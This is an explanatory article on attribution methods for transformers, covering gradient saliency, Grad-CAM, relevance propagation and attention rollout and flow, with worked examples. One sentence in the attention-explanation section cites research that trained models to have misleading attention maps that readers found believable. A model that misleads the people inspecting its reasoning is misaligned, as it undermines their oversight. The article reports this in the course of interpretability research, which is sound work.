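# Saliency and attribution methods for transformers: how gradient maps, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation were adapted

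## Three methods built for convolutional networks, and what a transformer changes

Saliency methods, also called attribution methods, score how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small squares of the image, and the scores usually appear as a heatmap over it. For a language model, they are words or pieces of words. Researchers developed the best-known methods between 2013 and 2017, mostly on convolutional networks, which are image models that slide small filters across a picture and pass the results through many layers. The transformer, a 2017 architecture in which every part of the input can draw information from every other part, has since become the standard for language modelling and much of computer vision. Several of the older methods rely on properties of convolutional networks that transformers lack,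 so researchers had to adapt them.

### What an attribution is for

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its method with a photograph of a cat and a dog. VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, gives the photograph a score for each of the thousand classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. These classes include "tiger cat" and "boxer". An attribution map should have its high values on the cat for "tiger cat" and on the dog for "boxer". A method is class-specific if its map changes in this way when the user picks another class. Some popular methods produce nearly the same map for both classes.

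A network takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and returns a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, in the notation of *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017). An attribution for class $c$ is a list $R^c = (R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N)$ with one number per input feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) adds a baseline to the definition, because a contribution only makes sense in comparison with something. For images, it suggests a black picture as the baseline.

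Heatmaps can help show whether a classifier bases its answers on a sensible part of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each word. It did well on held-out search results but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. That figure alone would have shown that something was wrong, but not what to fix. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network had learned the stereotype. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

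### Gradient saliency

The simplest method comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They begin with a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much the corresponding pixel of the image $I$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given photograph $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score:

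$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A single backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes all the derivatives. A colour pixel has three, one for each colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value. On the "tiger cat" map of the cat-and-dog photograph, a pixel is bright if a tiny change in its colour would shift the "tiger cat" score a lot.

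Raw gradient maps look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice and found that the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from $n$ copies of the image with random noise added, $\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum M_c(x + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2))$, where $M_c$ is the ordinary gradient map.

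A deeper difficulty is that sensitivity and contribution are different quantities. Ancona and colleagues use an investor whose capital in ten years will be $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar belongs in the second investment. But suppose the investor holds \$100,000 of the first and \$1,000 of the second. Then the first supplies \$105,000 of the final capital and the second only \$10,000. The ranking flips. To get the contributions, one multiplies each derivative by the value of its input, which is the method known as Gradient × Input:

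$$R^c_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

When an image patch or a word is represented by many numbers, the method multiplies each number by its gradient and sums the products to give one score. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying by the input means a black ball on a white background always scores 0 if black has the value 0, however much the classifier depends on it.

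Both formulas also break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at $x=2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and so is Gradient × Input. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

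$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the network's output $F$ with respect to input $i$. For the one-variable network, with a baseline of 0, the method returns 1, the full change in output. In general its scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues stop the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. By that depth the network has turned the photograph into a stack of feature maps. Each is a small grid of numbers from one filter, or channel, and each cell of the grid still corresponds to a region of the photograph. In VGG-16 the grids measure 14 × 14. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th map and $y^c$ for the class score before the softmax (the final step that turns scores into probabilities). Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight by averaging its gradients over all $Z$ cells:

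$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Then it adds up the maps with those weights and keeps only the positive part:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one channel responds to striped fur and has weight 0.5 for "tiger cat", while another responds to a short muzzle and has weight −0.8. A cell on the cat's flank with activations 4 and 1 gets $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$ and stays on the map. A cell on the dog's face with activations 0 and 5 gets −4, which the ReLU sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that localisation was worse without it. Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the 14 × 14 grid to the size of the photograph, so the map has no fine detail.

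Grad-CAM's formula relies on two properties of convolutional networks. Each cell in a late feature map corresponds to the same position in the picture, and each channel has roughly the same visual meaning wherever it activates, so one weight per channel is enough. The resulting maps are class-specific. The researchers showed 43 online workers visualisations of pictures with two labelled objects and asked which object each visualisation depicted. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, a sharper variant of the gradient map, and 61.23% of the time when the researchers multiplied that map by Grad-CAM.

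### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as a quantity to share out. The output unit starts with relevance equal to its own score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, layer by layer, until everything has reached the pixels. The governing requirement is conservation, meaning that the total stays the same at every layer:

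$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{j} R^{(l+1)}_j = \sum_i R^{(l)}_i = \dots = \sum_p R^{(1)}_p$$

For a linear layer, where unit $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the usual way to divide is the epsilon rule. Each input gets a share in proportion to what it put in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

For example, suppose a linear unit has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so the output is 4. If this is the network's output unit, its relevance is also 4. With $\epsilon = 0$, the input with value 2 receives $\frac{6}{4}\times 4 = 6$, and the input with value 1 receives $\frac{-2}{4}\times 4 = -2$. The shares sum to 4, as conservation requires, and the negative share marks an input that lowered the score. If the unit were instead in a hidden layer and received a relevance of 2 from above, the shares would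 be 3 and −1.

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the relevance passed down from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions were 6 and −5.9, the output would be 0.1, and without $\epsilon$ the unit would pass down 60 and −59 times its relevance. But $\epsilon$ also causes some relevance to be lost. With $\epsilon = 1$, the original unit passes down 4.8 and −1.6, which sum to 3.2 instead of 4. A bias also absorbs relevance. With a bias of 1, the output is 5, the inputs still get 6 and −2, and the bias takes the remaining 1. In practice, relevance is therefore only approximately conserved, and the amount lost depends on the network.

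Gradient × Input also gives 6 and −2 on this unit. Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule (with $\epsilon$ small enough to ignore) equals Gradient × Input with the slope $f'(z)$ of every activation function replaced by the ratio $f(z)/z$. For ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$, so the two methods return the same map in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. A sigmoid is not zero at $z = 0$, so its ratio can become enormous, and in Ancona and colleagues' experiments with sigmoid activations the maps became meaningless.

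Conservation by itself does not settle how to divide. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that a method could spread the score evenly over the image, or give all of it to the top-left pixel, and still conserve the total. They wanted a reason to prefer particular rules, and they took it from the Taylor expansion. Choose a root point $\tilde x$, an input close to $x$ at which the function is zero (for instance, the same photograph with the cat blurred out). To first order,

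$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde x}(x_p - \tilde x_p)$$

and each term is the relevance of one pixel. Finding a good root for a whole network is slow and may be impossible. Deep Taylor decomposition does a separate small expansion for every neuron, where roots are easy to find, and chains the results together.

The choice of root determines the rule. If all inputs to a neuron are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU, Montavon and colleagues look for the root by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights. In the two-input unit this means lowering the first input from 2 until the output $3x_1 - 2$ reaches zero, at $x_1 = \frac{2}{3}$. The slope 3 times the distance $\frac{4}{3}$ is 4, so the first input receives all the relevance and the second none. In general this gives the $z^+$ rule,

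$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w^+_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where $w^+$ keeps only the positive weights. It conserves relevance and never produces a negative score. The proof covers a one-layer network with non-negative inputs and biases that are zero or below; for deeper networks the argument needs an additional model of how a layer's activations determine the relevance above it. Even so, the derivation turned what had been a sensible heuristic into a consequence of stated assumptions. One of those assumptions, that activations are non-negative, matters a great deal for transformers.

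### Inside a transformer block

A vision transformer first cuts the photograph into square patches. At 224 × 224 pixels, with patches 16 pixels wide, the photograph of the cat and dog becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. The network flattens the pixel values of each patch, maps them to a vector of $D$ numbers, and adds a positional encoding that marks where the patch came from. The resulting vector is called a token. In a language model, the tokens are words or fragments of words, and the vector for each comes from a learned table. Many models add one more token, [CLS], which represents no part of the input, and the classifier uses only that token's final state. With [CLS] included, the photograph is now a table $X$ of 197 rows and $D$ columns.

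The table passes through a stack of identical blocks. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, set out the standard block in detail, and it starts with layer normalisation, or LayerNorm. For each token separately, LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the token's $D$ numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

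Next comes attention. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how strongly the first should draw on the second. The softmax exponentiates the scores for each query and divides by their sum, which makes them positive weights that add up to 1. Two scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The token's new content is the average of all the value vectors under these weights. With queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_h$ for the length of a query,

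$$\mathrm{head}_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_h K_h^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) V_h$$

A block runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so one head might link a patch of the cat's ear to the other ear while another links it to the background. A further matrix combines their outputs. The block then adds the result to its input table through a shortcut called the residual connection, so each token keeps its old content along with what attention added.

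The second half of the block processes each token separately. After another LayerNorm, a two-layer network called the MLP transforms the token, and a second residual connection adds the result back. The MLP's activation function is usually GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. GELU resembles a smoothed ReLU, but its output for negative inputs is slightly negative instead of zero. For example, an input of −1 gives about −0.16. The order of the steps varies between models. BERT, an early language transformer, normalises after attention and the MLP instead of before them.

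### Where the old assumptions fail

Grad-CAM needs a stack of spatial maps, but a transformer has a list of tokens. One can drop [CLS], fold the remaining 196 rows back into a 14 × 14 grid, the same size as the one in VGG-16, and treat the $D$ columns as channels. Wall and colleagues caution that the folding is for display and does not imply that the transformer represents space this way. After several rounds of attention, the token that began as the cat's ear also holds information from the dog and the carpet, so a grid cell no longer belongs to one region as it does in a convolutional layer. It is also unclear whether a column has a visual meaning of its own. In addition, each block contains several tables with the right shape for the formula.

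The rules of layer-wise relevance propagation do not directly cover attention. Bach and colleagues state that the rules apply directly only if a unit's activation has the form $x_j = g_j\big(\sum_i h_{ij}(x_i)\big)$, a function of a sum in which each term depends on a single input. Linear layers with ReLUs fit this form, and so does pooling, but attention multiplies a weight by a value vector, and both are computed from the image. In a linear unit, a fixed, learned number determines each input's share of the relevance. When an attention weight of 0.88 multiplies a value of 5, no such fixed number exists, and the epsilon rule does not specify how much of the resulting 4.4 to attribute to the value and how much to the query and key that set the weight.

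The softmax poses a different problem, because each weight depends on all the scores through the shared denominator. If two scores are both 0, the weights are both 0.5, so the output has a value to explain, but the inputs give no proportions for dividing it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a bias hidden inside the function. LayerNorm also falls outside the required form, because it divides a token by a standard deviation computed from that same token. Both LayerNorm and attention can violate the conservation of relevance. Bach and colleagues met a related problem in 2015 with the local normalisation step in some convolutional networks, and recommended a Taylor approximation for it instead of the direct rule.

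Transformers also have many negative activations, because LayerNorm centres each token around zero before the learned shift, and GELU adds a few more. The $z^+$ rule depends on activations being non-negative. With mixed signs, its denominator can approach zero, relevance shares can turn negative, and the guarantees of deep Taylor decomposition no longer hold. GELU also breaks the exact match between the epsilon rule and Gradient × Input. At $z = 1$, its slope is about 1.08 but its ratio of output to input, $f(z)/z$, is about 0.84, so the two methods give slightly different results at every MLP.

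None of these obstacles prevents computing plain gradients. Every operation in the block has a derivative, since training depends on it, and standard software returns gradient saliency for a transformer as readily as for VGG-16. For text, one takes the derivative with respect to a token's vector and then reduces the resulting gradient vector to one number. Arras and colleagues list several ways to do so: the sum of absolute values, the sum of squares, or the dot product with the token's vector, which is Gradient × Input. They also restate that a gradient describes how the score would respond to a slight change in the input but does not explain the score itself.

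Adaptations of old methods to transformers fall into three grades, depending on how much new work they need. In the first, the formula runs unchanged. The same equation goes in at the same place, and code written for convolutional networks returns a map. In the second, called a port, the equation stays the same but someone has to choose where to apply it. The architecture no longer determines which table of numbers goes into the equation, so two people can apply it correctly and get different heatmaps. In the third, the original equation doesn't cover some operation in the block, or gives a result that violates the principle behind the method, so someone has to derive a new rule. The grade reflects how much of the original justification still holds. It is a poor guide to quality, because a formula that runs unchanged can give a misleading map and a port can be useful.

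### Testing a heatmap

Researchers judge a map's quality by experiment because nobody has a list of the true contributions to compare it with. Perturbation tests measure how the model's output changes as parts of the input are removed or restored. The deletion test, as Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and a fast fall in the model's confidence counts in the map's favour. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a fast rise in confidence counts in the map's favour. The area under the confidence curve summarises each test in one number. Arras and colleagues trace the approach to pixel experiments in computer vision, which researchers later extended to words and tokens.

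These tests need no human labels and measure whether the highlighted parts matter to this particular model, but they have two weaknesses. Sundararajan and colleagues object that an image with parts removed resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange, regardless of whether the map is right. Which method does better can also depend on how many pixels are removed. When Ancona and colleagues compared two methods on a handwritten zero, removing the pixels chosen by single-pixel occlusion had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 removals, the set chosen by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect.

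A second family of tests measures how much a map overlaps with the object. Someone outlines the cat by hand, and the test scores how much of the "tiger cat" map falls inside the outline, or whether its brightest point does. Selvaraju and colleagues used boxes instead. They kept the cells above 15% of the maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region, and compared it with the annotated box. For the top predicted class, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.51%, against 61.12% for gradient saliency on the same network. Such a test can show that a method is class-specific, and it suits anyone who wants to locate objects with little effort, but it cannot establish that a map reflects what the model used. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf under the insect also received attribution. If the classifier does use the leaf, an accurate map scores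 lower for including it. Conversely, the doctor-and-nurse classifier's heatmaps would have scored well even though the model relied on a stereotype, because they fell on faces, well inside any outline of a person.

Leave-one-out is the most direct comparison. Remove one part, run the model again, and record the difference:

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version of occlusion, which covers parts of an image and tracks the classifier's output. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the results of masking patches and found a rank correlation of 0.254 over 2,510 images, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Both correlations are low. Occlusion requires running the model once for each covered part, so a vision transformer with 196 patches needs 196 runs per image.

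Leave-one-out is exact for each part alone but can mislead about parts that work together. If a score equals the larger of two inputs and both are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both zero, even though the score depends entirely on them. The cat's two ears could behave like this. Ancona and colleagues prove that the other methods they compare, including Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and the epsilon rule, also cannot correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly. Because one number per feature cannot represent interactions, a heatmap and a leave-one-out score may disagree even when both were calculated correctly.

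## From raw attention weights to attention rollout and attention flow, 2019 to 2020

Leave-one-out is slow, but attention weights need no extra computation because a transformer produces them on every forward pass. They also look like an attribution, with one positive number per token. Language processing researchers had drawn them as heatmaps over sentences for years, at first with recurrent networks, and often took the heavily weighted words to be the reason for the model's answer. In 2019, several groups tested whether this interpretation was correct.

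### The dispute over attention as explanation

Most models in the dispute were simpler than transformers. An encoder, usually a recurrent network, read the text word by word in both directions and produced a state vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer assigned each state a weight $\alpha_t$, and a classifier received the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test the agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDB, attention had an average $\tau$ of 0.37 with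 gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, the average with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the word states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights fell mainly on "waste". Shuffling them at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They then searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that favoured words such as "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, strongly negative. Such alternatives existed for a large share of texts in most datasets. The main exception was hospital notes of patients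 with diabetes, where a few words seem to determine the prediction and moving attention away from them did change the output.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the attention layer's own inputs, regardless of how those inputs relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and reran the classification layer. Removing the item with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which supports the claim. But in their main model, which attends over the sentences of a document, 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, kept the same predicted class after either removal.

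They then removed items from the top of a ranking down until the prediction changed, reasoning that a good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. For 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on more than half of the documents.

Both pairs of researchers found that the encoder strongly affected their results. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word alone, the agreement between attention and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith compared recurrent encoders with convolutional ones, which combine each word with only two neighbours on either side, and with no encoder at all. The less information the encoder mixed between words, the fewer items they had to remove to change the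 prediction. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, sometimes better. In a recurrent network, the state at "waste" also carries information from the rest of the review, so a large weight on that state is not necessarily a large weight on the word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from adversarial weights, because Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text and no trained model had produced them. An average IMDB review has 179 words, which the classifier reduces to one number, so many weightings can be expected to give the same answer. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

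Wiegreffe and Pinter added four tests. The first replaced learned attention with equal weights for every word. This barely reduced performance on two news datasets (on one, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so we learn little from manipulating attention there. The second retrained the model from eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary with the seed alone. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's divergent weights for that group less striking.

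The third test used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If attention weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the recurrent model. The recurrent model's weights evidently contain information about which words matter, and this information is not specific to that model.

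The fourth test replaced the adversarial weights with an adversarial model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network $a$ to match the predictions $\hat y_b$ of an ordinary network $b$ while moving its attention as far away as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here TVD and KL measure the distance between distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to divergence in attention. On IMDB, one such model matched the ordinary model's accuracy with clearly different attention, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found for single texts. But the simpler network did worse with the adversarial weights than with the ordinary ones, scoring 0.700 against 0.905 on IMDB. The two sets of weights worked equally well only on a dataset about anaemia.

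Later work did not settle the question. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a way to train models to have misleading attention weights. Human readers found these attention maps more believable than those from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries. However, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training did not produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. Attention may have been easy to manipulate in the early tests partly because they used binary classification.

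Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation one wants. Attention can supply a plausible explanation, which only has to make sense to a reader. A faithful explanation has to reflect what the model did, and they agreed that adversarial models are a reason for caution when attention is used for that purpose. The finding about encoders is the most worrying for transformers, because every transformer block mixes the tokens again.

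### Tokens that no longer stand for themselves

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) took up this problem in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They trained a transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer to predict, from the [CLS] token, whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", it should choose the singular because the subject is "key", and "cabinets" is a distractor. The model was right 96% of the time.

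The attention weights differed from position to position in the first layers but were almost uniform above the third. By then each position held a mixture of the whole sentence, so attending to any of them gave much the same information. The weight that [CLS] gives to the "key" position in layer 6 applies to whatever information has accumulated there. To measure how much [CLS] draws on the word "key", one has to trace the attention back through all the layers to the input. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of doing this, attention rollout and attention flow.

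### Attention rollout

Both methods start by accounting for the residual connection. Let $W$ be a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads, in which row $i$ contains the weights that token $i$ gives to every token. If $V_l$ is the table of token vectors at layer $l$, then in simplified form

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)\,V_l$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $W$ sums to 1, and so does each row of $I$, so the rows of $W + I$ sum to 2. Halving them restores proportions:

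$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

This step makes most of rollout's questionable simplifications. It treats the residual connection and the attention output as equally large. It ignores the value and output matrices, the MLP and LayerNorm. It also averages the heads, although one head may matter much more than another. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions. They wanted a method that needs only attention weights and works on any model that has them.

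If an entry of $A$ is the proportion of one token's content that comes from another, then the proportion that travels along a path through several layers is the product of the entries on that path. The total from an input token to a later token is the sum over all paths between them. Matrix multiplication computes exactly this sum of products, so the rollout at layer $L$ is

$$\tilde A = A_L\,A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

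The row for [CLS] gives one number per input token. For a vision transformer, the patch entries of that row form the heatmap.

Take two tokens and two layers, with attention matrices

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, token 1 attends equally to both positions, so the raw weights give 0.5 and 0.5. Adding the residual connection turns the matrices into

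$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

Token 1 can reach input 1 by two paths. It can stay at position 1 in both layers, which contributes $0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.675$, or go through position 2, which contributes $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, for a total of 0.725. For input 2, the paths contribute $0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.075$ and $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, for a total of 0.275. The two scores sum to 1, so rollout attributes almost three quarters to input 1, whereas the raw weights were equal.

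### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats them as a network of pipes. Each token at each layer is a node, and the corresponding entry of $A$ is the capacity of the pipe between two nodes. At every intermediate node, the flow in must equal the flow out. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen token in the top layer, which standard graph algorithms can compute.

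A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so attention flow uses the minimum of the weights along the path instead of their product. In the example, the direct path from token 1 to input 1 carries $\min(0.75, 0.9) = 0.75$ and the path through position 2 carries $\min(0.25, 0.2) = 0.2$, for a flow of 0.95. For input 2, the paths carry $\min(0.75, 0.1) = 0.1$ and $\min(0.25, 0.8) = 0.25$, for a flow of 0.35. Adding the paths works here because, with two layers, the paths to one input share no pipes. Deeper networks require the full algorithm because their paths do share pipes.

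The scores 0.95 and 0.35 sum to 1.3 rather than 1 because the method solves a separate problem for each input token, and each solution can use the full capacity of the same pipes. Rollout estimates how much content arrives from an input token, whereas flow gives the most that could arrive. As a result, flow tends to spread high scores over a group of tokens, while rollout produces sharper maps.

Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give the complexity as $O(d \cdot n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2 \cdot n^4)$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. With 12 layers and the 197 tokens of the cat-and-dog photograph, and ignoring constant factors, rollout takes roughly 470,000 steps and flow 217 billion.

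Attention rollout and attention flow were designed for transformers, not adapted from methods for convolutional networks, which have no attention matrices. Neither uses the class score or its gradient.

### The test on verb number

Abnar and Zuidema checked the scores against two references. The first was a form of leave-one-out they call blank-out, which replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The second was input gradients. For 2,000 test sentences, they measured the Spearman rank correlation between each reference and the scores that each attention method assigned for [CLS]. A third comparison used 100 sentences and a DistilBERT model, a smaller version of BERT, that others had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

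| | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 | DistilBERT gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow both correlate far better with blank-out than raw attention does. Flow also correlates better with gradients than rollout does, and Abnar and Zuidema considered it more reliable. But raw attention in the first layer already has a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out, almost equal to rollout's best result. In this small model, tracing attention through six layers mostly recovered what the first layer had shown before the tokens mixed. The correlations also varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.39 at layer 6.

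The results were worse on DistilBERT, an ordinary pretrained model with an ordinary task. None of the three methods scored above 0.14 for agreement with gradients at any layer Abnar and Zuidema reported. Gradients are an imperfect reference, and they did not report blank-out results for DistilBERT, so the low scores may be due as much to the gradients as to attention. Still, their strongest evidence comes from one small model trained on one grammatical task.

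Abnar and Zuidema also tested the methods on pronouns. In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", BERT has to fill in "his" or "her", and both rollout and flow gave more weight to the person who matched the pronoun it chose. In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", only flow gave more weight to the matching person. Two examples are too few to show which method is better.

### What the attention matrices leave out

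Rollout is not class-specific because it uses the same attention matrices for every class. For the photograph of the cat and dog, it produces the same map whether the user asks about "tiger cat" or "boxer". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the same point about vision transformers, but also defends rollout as the closest available readout of how information moves from the patches to [CLS]. Tracing that movement is a reasonable use of rollout, but it is different from explaining a class score. From 2021, researchers made the maps class-specific by weighting the attention matrices with gradients of the chosen class's score.

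The methods also cannot show that a token counts against an answer, because attention weights are never negative, and neither are their products or minimums. In one sentence that the verb model classified correctly, rollout and flow gave high scores to both the subject, "article", and the distractor, "systems". Presumably "article" pushed the model towards the right answer and "systems" pushed it away, but the scores don't show this difference.

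A high attention weight does not guarantee an effect, because attention passes on the weight multiplied by a value vector. If token 1 gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value vector is close to zero, it receives almost nothing from that token, but rollout still counts 0.9. The MLP can then amplify, transform or cancel what token 1 receives, and neither rollout nor attention flow takes this into account.

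*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this gap between what reaches a position and what the model does with it. The study examined why translation models sometimes drop a "not". When translating between English and German and between English and Chinese, the models handled 91.7 to 95.7% of negations correctly, and in three of the four directions the most common error was omitting the negation. One possible cause was that the word never reached the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation. The researchers computed the attention flow between the decoder's layers and the source words, but found no deficiency in it that could be used to detect or fix the errors.

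Causal masking adds a further bias in language models that generate text. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so content from the first tokens has more routes forward. Suppose there are three tokens and each attends equally to every token it can see. In any single layer, token 3 gives tokens 1 and 2 the same weight, but token 2 also attends to token 1, while token 1 attends only to itself. After two layers, rollout for token 3 gives 0.32 to token 1 and 0.24 to token 2, and after twelve layers token 1 has 0.94 of the total. Because each token spreads its attention equally, the mask alone produces this result. Abnar and Zuidema, whose own model had no mask, warned about the problem and suggested normalising by the number of tokens each position can see. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends attention flow to decoders and encoder-decoder models.

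Some newer transformers use sparse attention, which keeps only the strongest connections in each layer and sets the rest to zero. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) applies rollout to such a model, which estimates pulse from video of a person's skin. About 48% of the weight that rollout assigned between different positions fell on pairs that the sparse attention had disconnected, because two positions without a direct link can still be linked through a third. A corrected version of rollout increased the share of the map that fell on skin in all 141 clips, raising the median from 0.57 to 0.68. It is less clear whether the original map was wrong, since information can also travel along indirect routes in the model, and plain rollout did about as well as raw attention on a test of faithfulness.

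### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

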